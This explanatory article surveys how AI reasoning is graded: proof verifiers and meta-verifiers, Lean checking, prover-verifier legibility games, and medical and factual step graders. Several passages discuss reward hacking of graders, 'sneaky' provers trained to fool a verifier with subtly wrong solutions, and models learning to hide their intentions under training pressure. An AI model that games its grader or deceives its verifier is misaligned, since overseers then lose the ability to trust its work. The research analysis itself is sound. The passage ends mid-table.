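DeepSeek's grader, the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It has no reference solution, because Shao and colleagues wanted a method that could also work on open problems. It also applies the same general criteria to every problem, rather than a separate rubric for each. Here is how three invented proofs about n² + n would probably score:

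| Proof | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "n² + n = n(n + 1). One of two consecutive numbers is even, so the product is even." | 1 | Complete |
| "n² + n = n(n + 1), which is always even." | 0.5 | Sound, but omits a reason |
| "n = 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 6 and 12, so it is always even." | 0 | Examples don't prove a general rule |

A proof can't earn full marks by citing a published result unless it proves that result too.

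To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. If a mathematician gave a proof the score s and the verifier predicts s′, the verifier's reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the verifier's report contains two set phrases and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, correct formatting alone earns no reward, unlike in R1-Zero's training.

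### Checking the verifier's criticisms

This reward depends on the verifier's score but not on whether the faults the verifier reports are real. If the verifier reads the second proof above, falsely objects that n² + n does not equal n(n + 1), and gives 0.5, it still earns the full reward because the score is right.

Shao and colleagues closed the gap with a second grader, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the faults in the verifier's report are real and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of reports on the same three-point scale, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. Its own rating of each report, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

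R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

If the meta-verifier scores the false objection 0, the verifier now gets no reward for it. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high scores from it, so some of the gain could be reward hacking. Mathematicians could test this by rating the new reports themselves.

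The meta-verifier may need a grader too, but Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. For example, anyone can dismiss the false objection by multiplying out n(n + 1). However, the meta-verifier mainly guards against invented faults. If the verifier misses a fault, training can correct the verifier only if the proof has an accurate score to compare with the verifier's score.

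### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The model that writes the proofs, the generator, started as a copy of the verifier. When the researchers first asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_Z)

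R_Z = R_score × R_meta

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score measures how close the generator's own score s′ comes to it, and R_meta is the quality of the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the generator correctly explains why, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1, or 0.62. With the right format, other combinations give these rewards:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Quality of self-assessment | Reward |
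|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a given proof, the generator gets up to 0.24 more reward for reporting the faults than for denying them. Fixing them brings a higher reward than reporting them, so the generator's best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before it finishes.

The formula doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt, though. Suppose the verifier has a 60% chance of scoring a proof 1 and a 40% chance of scoring it 0. Claiming a score of 1 earns an average R_score of 0.6, while claiming 0.5 earns 0.5, so the generator should claim the proof is perfect.

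The generator also counts as "honest" if it merely agrees with the verifier. If both miss a fault, the generator gets the full reward for a flawed proof. This is a real risk because the generator started as a copy of the verifier and may miss the same faults.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues at first had mathematicians score these examples with help from the verifier's reports, then automated the scoring.

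The verifier reads each new proof several times. Suppose five of eight readings find no fault, one gives 0.5 and two give 0. The meta-verifier assesses each of the three critical readings repeatedly, and a majority of these assessments decides whether the reading's criticisms are valid. If both readings that gave 0 are judged valid, and the rule requires at least two, the proof gets the label 0. If only one is judged valid, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician. A proof gets the label 1 only if none of the criticisms are judged valid.

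In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

Repeated reading works well for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of catching a fault, eight readings will all miss it 43% of the time, but 64 will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier can't detect the fault at all, more readings don't help. The proof then gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it.

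### Contest results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and read each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 readings per problem before any revision. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight readings, preferably critical ones, and wrote a new proof from each pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 readings. Mathematicians marked the proofs that scored highest:

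| Contest | Solved completely | Points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3 |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8 |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is better evidence of honest self-assessment than agreement with the verifier is.

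DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested, on a set of 91 problems, but this comparison is less convincing because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to write proofs that this verifier accepts, which gave it an advantage over the other two models.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant removes the need to trust a learned grader. The best known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes both the statement and the proof in Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and results it has already checked. A confident tone has no effect on the result, and an unproved claim such as "which is always even" fails the check unless the software can fill in the missing steps.

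The drawback used to be the work of translating a proof into formal language, but models now do much of it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an August 2026 release for which people prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. On 18 October that year, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and it formalised the proof the next day. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October, as it explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

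By October 2026, OpenAI had published a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, and the proof had passed Lean's checks. As recently as July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean, thought AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler.

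### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Small differences in convention can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof that n − 5 = 0 for some natural number n other than 5, even though most readers would take that statement to be false.

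This check matters when results are released in bulk. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at OpenAI's 372 results four days after their release on 6 October. They found that 42% had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in mathematical research.

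Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof. The formal statement of the 199-page zeta result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for tricks. An expert can learn what the model proved by reading those nine lines carefully, without reading the 199 pages.

### Whether anyone understands the proof

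That expert still won't know why the result is true. Buzzard describes understanding a result as making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. A validity check by a model or by Lean doesn't test for this.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which people found with Anthropic's Claude Fable in July 2026, shows the difference. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. Roughly, it says that if such a map can be undone near every point, then it can be undone as a whole. The counterexample sends each point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

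(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map has an inverse near every point. But it has no overall inverse, because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement.

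In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls this an extremely quick verification of what looks like a "massive miracle". For a typical map of this kind, the determinant would be a polynomial with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). These must all cancel to zero, although each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

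Tao then explains most of why the counterexample works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product and the multiplication can't be undone as a whole. But if the linear polynomial's root differs from the quadratic's roots, it stays clear after a small change which root belongs to the linear polynomial, so the multiplication can be undone for nearby pairs. The counterexample is essentially this multiplication, restricted to a set of pairs that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify by calculation that the set has this structure, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

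People explained the Jacobian counterexample within about a day, but other proofs take longer to absorb. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that settles a question he had left open in 2016. He presumes it is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found the reasoning document OpenAI supplied "interesting but opaque".

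There are also practical reasons to want understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use them to do new things, some of practical value, though he notes that people could also leave this work to AI models. OpenAI calls the manuscripts in its late October release "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

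### Training solutions to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that others can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get right answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions produced after less training.

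Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller verifier, with about a thousandth of the larger model's training compute. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, then learned to write solutions that would convince the verifier, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's next round of training so that the same trick would not work again.

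In one problem, Aliya is three years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and a father is five times as old as Shawna. One sneaky solution correctly restated that Shawna was three times as old as Aliya, but then calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 75. The correct ages are 9 and 45. The solution's arithmetic is right, so a reader has to compare it with the problem to notice the error.

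The reward depended on V′, the verifier's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- V′, if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

A helpful solution with a right answer therefore earned −1 if the verifier found it less convincing than average. The researchers also tried putting correctness first, but training worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to judge the mathematics.

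After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before the training, and the prover had become more accurate. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a model can more easily predict the mistakes of another model like itself. DeepSeek's generator and verifier are the same size, so success with its verifier doesn't show that people will find its proofs easy to follow.

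The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers, so it doesn't show that the method would work for research proofs. It may also overestimate the tax, since the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest leaving the prover's reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable solution, partly because training pressure on the reasoning might teach a model to hide its intentions.

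Kim and Lee (2026) developed this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only to be correct, then leave it unchanged and train a "translator" to put its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The translated argument can be valid without being faithful to the solver's reasoning. Validity is enough for a proof, but not for an overseer who wants to know how the solver reached its answer.

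## Medical reasoning: checking each step against medical knowledge

A logic check can't catch a false premise, such as the 5,000 mg maximum in the paracetamol example. This matters especially in medicine, where traces rely on many facts about drugs and diseases that the question doesn't give. The grader has to know these facts or look them up.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. A man with bladder cancer has ringing ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The question asks how the drug responsible acts against the cancer. In short, one model reasoned as follows:

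1. Of the drugs that fit the options, taxanes are the likeliest to damage hearing.
2. Taxanes work by making microtubules (part of a cell's internal skeleton) too stable.
3. So the answer is the option about microtubules.

The first step is false, although the second is true and the conclusion follows. The drug was cisplatin, which is a standard treatment for this cancer, often damages hearing, and works by cross-linking DNA. On a similar question in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), another model gave the related drug carboplatin as the cause and wrongly stated that it works by producing free radicals. Both conclusions would pass a validity check.

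### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* gives each trace two scores. The first, the Knowledge Index, is the share of steps judged to agree with medical textbooks. To compute it, GPT-4o splits the trace into steps and turns the medical claim in each step into a question. A search of the textbooks supplies a reference, and GPT-4o judges whether the step agrees with it.

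The second score, Info Gain, measures how much the steps raise a separate model's confidence in the right answer. It uses perplexity, which falls as a model finds a text less surprising. If PPL_i is the perplexity of the right answer after step i, and the trace has t steps, then

Info Gain = [ (PPL_0 − PPL_1) + (PPL_1 − PPL_2) + … + (PPL_(t−1) − PPL_t) ] / t

The middle terms cancel, leaving (PPL_0 − PPL_t)/t, so Info Gain depends only on the starting and final perplexities and the number of steps. Because it measures utility rather than validity, a false step such as the 5,000 mg maximum could raise Info Gain while lowering the Knowledge Index.

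The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on medical questions. One was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and the other was a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over five medical tests:

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Knowledge Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fine-tuned | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 64.2 |
| R1-distilled, fine-tuned | 38.1 | 56.5 |
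| R1-distilled, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 54.3 |

The distilled model, trained mainly on mathematics and code, did worse on both measures. Learning to reason like R1 evidently did not teach it the medical facts it needed.

The ordinary model had a Knowledge Index of 49.7. Fine-tuning raised this to 63.4, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 60.2, although the reward checked only answers. Based on a case study, the researchers think the model learned to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false claims, rather than learning new facts.

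Fine-tuning also lowered Info Gain by more than a third on average, which the researchers interpret as worse reasoning. But the fine-tuned model wrote redundant steps, which lower the average gain per step, so it may have reasoned about as well as before in more words.

On four of the five tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Info Gain. The overall correlation with the Knowledge Index was 0.998, but it comes from only a few versions of two small models. With so few points, a correlation that high can easily arise by chance or because training improved both accuracy and the Knowledge Index.

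### What counts as a factual error

In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) label a step as a factual error if any atomic claim in it (a single statement that can be checked by itself) is false or lacks support in established medical knowledge. They judge each step separately. A step that repeats an earlier false claim counts as another error, but a valid inference from that claim does not.

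One of their questions asks what pattern of blood flow an ultrasound scan shows in the veins of the leg. The correct answer is "monophasic". The model stated that the flow is triphasic, attributed this to valves opening in sequence, and chose the option that matched "the triphasic pattern observed in the lower limb veins". All three steps are errors, because the model invented a mechanism in the second and repeated its false claim in the third. The third step would have passed if the model had written only "If the flow is triphasic, the answer is C".

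GPT labelled about 10,000 steps in this way, with access to the right answer. Two graduate students then divided the questions between them and checked claims against medical and biological references. They reviewed every trace with a wrong answer. For traces with right answers, they reviewed a random sample of 100 questions, or about 400 steps, and found more than 95% of the labels accurate. Most labels on traces with right answers therefore come from GPT alone, and checking only the final answer would miss every error in these traces.

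Factual errors appeared in 36% of steps on the medical test set and 22% on a biology set. Zhao and colleagues' figures combine right and wrong answers, but other studies give some idea of how often the reasoning behind a right answer contains errors.

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (2025), the best model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis correctly about 95% of the time, but medical experts judged nearly 68% of its reasoning incorrect. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 63% of cases had a correct diagnosis with incorrect reasoning, because only about 5% had a wrong diagnosis.

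*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) counts steps instead of whole traces. On 100 cases, a 14-billion-parameter model made errors in 58 of the 247 steps (23%) that led to right answers, and in 165 of the 360 steps (46%) that led to wrong ones. Some of these errors were misread images or bad inferences rather than false medical claims. In the right-answer traces, only 3 of the 91 steps marked as critical had errors, compared with 55 of the other 156. A right answer was thus fairly good evidence that the critical steps were sound, but not that the other steps were.

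Even a low error rate per step adds up over a long trace. If 90% of steps were factually correct and errors were independent, only 35% of ten-step traces would be free of errors. In practice, errors can cluster, as in the ultrasound example, which would make the share of error-free traces higher.

Results also depend on how a study defines an error. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) looked for faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early and found them in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). The rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. Invented information was rare, and none of the errors could have directly harmed a patient.

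### Looking up facts at the risky steps

Zhao and colleagues use their labels to train PULSE, a small detector that decides when a model should look something up. It reads the model's internal activity rather than its text, measuring how the internal representation of a step changes in direction and size from each layer of the network to the next. These changes tend to be more erratic when the step contains a false claim, so PULSE uses them to estimate the chance of an error.

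The detector is far from exact. On the medical test set, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged 86% of the false steps, but only half of the steps it flagged were false. When it flags a step, the system searches a collection of medical statements, adds a relevant passage to the prompt, and has the model write the step again. The table compares this with no retrieval and with retrieval at every step:

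| Questions and source of facts | No retrieval (%) | Every step (%) | Flagged steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian medical entrance exams, facts written by GPT-5.1 | 57.0 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| JAMA (a US medical journal) cases, facts written by GPT-5.1 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| 500 of the JAMA cases, public textbooks | 51.4 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| 600 MedQA questions, public StatPearls articles | 61.7 | 61.3 | 63.5 |

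The large gains in the first two rows depend on an unusually helpful collection. GPT-5.1 was given the test questions, the right answers and the model's own traces when it wrote the collection, so it contains the facts needed to correct that model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that gave away answers, but the collection still matches the questions more closely than a real library would. With public textbooks, every form of retrieval made results worse. With StatPearls, a medical reference work, PULSE gained 1.8 points, or 11 questions out of 600.

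The timing of retrieval still seems to matter. On the JAMA cases, PULSE scored 58.8%, while triggering retrieval at random about as often scored 55.3%. With Qwen, PULSE made on average 54% as many searches as retrieval at every step, and with a Llama model it made 28% as many.

Accurate information can also mislead a model if it is retrieved at the wrong point in the reasoning. In one case, a girl had unusual growths on both retinas that suggested an inherited disorder, and the right next step was a family history and genetic testing. A rival detector triggered a search that returned accurate information about surgery. The model then recommended surgery before anyone had confirmed the diagnosis, an error that checking the retrieved facts would not have prevented.

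The same detector worked on legal questions without any legal training data. On 1,101 multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy from 28.5% without retrieval to 42.2%. Retrieval at every step reached 40.0% and needed almost twice as many searches. This is evidence that the internal signal isn't specific to medicine. However, the experiment measured only whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how many of the legal claims in the traces were true.

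### A verifier that searches

Zhang and colleagues leave the model that answers the question unchanged and train a second model, Med-TIV, to judge its traces. This verifier reads the question and the trace, writes an analysis, and can query a search engine that returns the three most relevant documents from a collection of about 24 million medical abstracts and textbook passages. It can search as often as needed before it outputs 1 if the trace has no errors and 0 otherwise.

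Training uses a variant of GRPO, the method from DeepSeek-R1, with the reward

R = R_c × R_f

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the trace's label and 0 otherwise. R_f is 1 if the output has the right format, 0.25 if it repeats the answer tags too often, and 0 if the format is wrong. As with DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, correct formatting alone gets no reward.

Before each round, the verifier attempts every candidate case several times. If all its attempts earn the same reward, the case is too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so the researchers discard it. They keep drawing new cases until they have 20,000. The verifier is better in the second round, so the same rule discards more easy cases.

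The reward depends only on the verdict and its format, not on the criticisms or the searches. A verifier that rejects a bad trace for an imaginary reason therefore gets the full reward. DeepSeek fixed this problem with its meta-verifier.

In the chemotherapy example, the verifier searched for the side effects of cisplatin, worked out that the answer should be DNA cross-linking, and rejected the trace. It never looked up the claim the trace depended on, that taxanes damage hearing. Solving the question again is a good way to reject wrong answers, but it may miss a false step in a trace that reaches the right answer.

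To measure the gains, Zhang and colleagues had a model write 32 traces per question. The verifier discarded those it judged faulty, and the most common answer among the rest won. The table gives accuracy on MedQA:

| Model that answers | One trace (%) | Vote among 32 (%) | Vote after verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
| AlphaMed-7B (a medical model) | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
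| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

Verification improved on an ordinary vote by 8.9 points for the weakest model, but by only 1.4 and 0.7 points for the other two. The weakest model may have gained more partly because the verifier could answer the questions itself. The verifier started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scores 70.9% on MedQA by itself, well above the weakest model.

Search contributed little. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning without search raised Qwen2.5-7B from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search brought it to 70.5%. For AlphaMed, search added 1.0 point. MedQA covers standard medical knowledge, much of which the verifier has probably memorised, so search might matter more on rarer topics.

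The gains also require many traces, and the verifier has to read each one, sometimes running several searches. Zhang and colleagues report that their method is eight times as efficient as earlier medical graders, because it reached 72.1% with four traces, while the best earlier grader reached 70.0% with 32. This comparison counts only the traces the answering model writes, not the verifier's own text or searches. Training took two rounds on four high-end GPUs, and the second round added only 0.6 points.

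### Which errors graders miss

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly test how well graders find false steps, which higher accuracy on answers doesn't show. They took correct traces for 6,500 medical questions, had language models insert errors of 14 types, and had 86 physicians review the results. One altered trace includes an invented blood-test result, uses it in two later steps, and still reaches the right diagnosis.

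Their score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. Graders with similar scores can behave very differently, so the table also gives both rates:

| Grader | Score | Wrong steps caught (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 57.9 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
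| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 46.8 | 9.7 | 96.4 |
| Med-PRM (medical step grader) | 56.1 | 83.8 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on similar examples | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 |

The small medical models did much worse than the large general ones, so training on medical text isn't enough to make a model a good grader. Med-PRM caught many errors but also rejected most correct steps. Step graders built for mathematics did poorly on medical reasoning too. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did well on mathematics but caught only 31.7% of the wrong medical steps.

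The next table breaks down the results by error type. The first two columns of figures give the average scores of nine leading general models and of five medical models on traces that contain the error. These columns vary little because most damaged traces also contain other errors. The last column covers only the steps with that error and gives the share that the trained Qwen3-8B caught.

| Inserted error | General models | Medical models | Trained grader: caught (%) |
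|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 72.7 | 55.9 | 97.5 |
| Distracting information | 67.0 | 53.3 | 95.5 |
| Redundant step | 64.5 | 54.2 | 94.6 |
| Invented finding | 70.0 | 54.2 | 86.4 |
| Too few diagnoses considered | 69.5 | 54.3 | 84.9 |
| Missing safety check | 72.9 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| False medical fact | 70.6 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| Missing prerequisite step | 71.4 | 55.5 | 53.4 |

Even after training, the grader missed about a third of the false medical facts and nearly half of the missing prerequisites. A false fact may look wrong only to a reader who knows the truth, and a missing prerequisite leaves no false sentence to find. Training the grader on cases with missing safety checks, instead of an equal number of similar cases without this error, raised the share of these errors it caught by 20 percentage points, but also caused more false alarms on undamaged traces.

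Some of the trained grader's success may come from the style of the inserted errors. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and showed it one step at a time, without the question or the rest of the trace. It scored 67.6 on pairs of steps matched for length and position. Wording alone can therefore reveal some of the errors, although this doesn't prove that the trained grader relies on it. Models' natural mistakes may lack these clues, so the grader could do worse on them.

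### Clinical rubrics and fixed rules

A rubric can reveal omissions by listing what a good answer must contain. The Chinese medical model Baichuan-M2 comes with a verifier that scores answers against clinical rubrics. A rubric might give points for asking about allergies or ruling out a dangerous alternative, so an answer that skips either step loses points even if every sentence in it is true.

Rubric grading can fail because a model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, training against a weak rubric grader increasingly produced answers that earned undeserved credit. A rubric for answers also does little to assess the reasoning trace. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores the reasoning separately, so that a right answer with invalid or incomplete reasoning gets a low mark. It also warns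 that a high mark doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, instead use fixed rules to compute rewards for the steps. For the paracetamol question, such a rule could extract the stated maximum from the trace and compare it with an official table. It would reject 5,000 mg every time, no matter how confident the wording was.

A program can apply rules like this only if it can find the claims. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), a model first learns from artificial examples to write its traces in a predictable structure. A program then extracts each claim, compares it with known facts and rewards the model for true claims as well as for the right answer. The weight of each kind of claim changes during training, depending on how well the model already handles it.

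Fixed rules work well for checking doses, units and explicit guideline criteria. It is much harder to write a rule that decides whether a doctor has considered enough diagnoses, though a rubric can at least describe that requirement. A model could also satisfy the rules by making fewer of the claims they cover, unless the rules require particular claims to appear.

### Old references, disagreement and labels written by models

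All of these checks depend on a reference, and medical references go out of date. Zhang and colleagues warn that their collection may lack recent findings, rare diseases and regional guidelines. PULSE's definition has a similar problem, because a new discovery may be true before established knowledge supports it. Training a model against an outdated reference would reward outdated advice.

Up-to-date references can also differ, as the British and American pages on paracetamol do for people who weigh less than 50 kg. A trace that recommends less than 4,000 mg a day for a 45 kg person is consistent with the British page, but a grader with only the American page might mark it as unsupported.

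Experts don't always agree either. Zheng and colleagues had physicians independently label 5,763 steps from traces based on expert-written reasoning, and they agreed on 84.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was

κ = (0.847 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.69

where 0.506 is the chance agreement implied by the other two figures. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. If physicians disagree about one step in seven, a grader's "mistakes" will include steps that some physicians would have labelled the same way.

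Even in this benchmark, models influenced the labels. Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidate cases because the corrections failed this vote. The rule filters out careless corrections, but it may also remove cases in which a physician used knowledge that the models lacked. A grader that lacks the same knowledge would then score higher than it should.

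Physician review still improved the trained grader. Without it, the share of wrong steps the grader caught fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of undamaged traces with at least one false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. The released data include the physicians' original annotations and the models' votes, so other researchers can apply a different rule and see how much the results change.

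## Open-ended factual questions: grading sentences against sources

Medical graders can rely on textbooks and reference works, but a search engine has to answer questions on any subject using web pages, some of which are wrong. A grader that only compares an answer with those pages will pass an answer that copies their mistakes. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a grader, which they call a thinking-supervised reward model, that first judges whether each sentence agrees with the supplied documents and then whether it is true. They call agreement with the documents "faithfulness", but "support in the source" avoids confusion with the faithfulness of a trace.

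### Support first, then truth

The grader reads a question, the documents that a search returned, and an answer divided into numbered sentences. In one case, someone asked how to calculate the penalty when a seller refuses to deliver goods. One document stated that under the E-Commerce Law the seller owes the buyer three to ten times the payment, and the answer repeated this. The grader's output for that sentence had three parts:

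1. Support in the source: 1, because the document gives the same figure.
2. Reason: the law does not set a specific ratio, so the sentence contains a factual error.
3. Correctness: 0.

The human annotator agreed, noting that compensation depends on the contract or the actual loss. A grader that checked only whether the sources supported the sentence would have rewarded it. In the opposite case, no document gave the calories in ham sausage, but the grader accepted an answer of about 212 kcal per 100 grams because it matched common knowledge.

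The written reason helps to locate the error. Suppose a document gives 1949 as the publication date of *1984*, and an answer says Orwell wrote the book that year. He wrote it in 1948, so the document is right and the answer misuses it, but the label "wrong" alone could train the grader to treat the document as unreliable. Both verdicts above depend on the grader's memory. The grader can't look anything up, unlike the medical verifier that searches, so it may miss a document's error about an obscure law.

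The training data came from real queries to a Chinese search engine run by Tencent. The data contain 2,133 questions, 8,648 answers and 93,322 sentences, and 13% of the sentences are incorrect. One annotator marked whether the documents supported each sentence. Another saw that label, checked the sentence against web searches and reference works, and wrote a short reason for the verdict.

The grader first learned to imitate these labels and reasons. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for judging correctness and, at half the weight, for judging support. At first this made it worse at finding false sentences, probably because calling every sentence correct is right 87% of the time. It improved only when Ma and colleagues added a bonus for catching a false sentence and a penalty for missing one.

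### How many errors the grader finds

Ma and colleagues tested several graders on 214 new questions with about four answers each. The table gives the F1 score for finding false sentences and how often the grader identified the worst answer to a question:

| What the grader learned to judge | F1, false sentences | Worst answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer as a whole | 0.256 | 32.2 |
| Correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8 |
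| Support, then correctness | 0.324 | 34.8 |
| Support, reason, then correctness | 0.338 | 36.4 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9 |

These scores are low. About 12% of the test sentences are false, so a grader that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.22. If the best grader's misses and false alarms are equally common, its F1 of 0.345 means that it misses about two thirds of the false sentences and that about two thirds of its flags are wrong. Picking at random would find the worst of four answers 25% of the time. The full method finds it 2.1 percentage points more often than an ordinary sentence grader does, a difference of four or five questions.

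### The grader as a reward

A weak grader can still be a useful reward if its errors are not all in the same direction. Ma and colleagues used their weak grader to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer questions from search results. The grader scored each sentence of the answer, but not any reasoning before the answer. A second grader judged the usefulness of the whole answer by comparing it with a good reference answer, and its score counted twice as much as the first grader's.

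GPT-4.1 judged the results on 94 difficult search queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. "Better" and "worse" count how often it found an answer more or less useful than the original model's:

| Reward | Search: fully correct | Search: correct sentences (%) | Search: better / worse | CRUD: fully correct | CRUD: correct sentences (%) | CRUD: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
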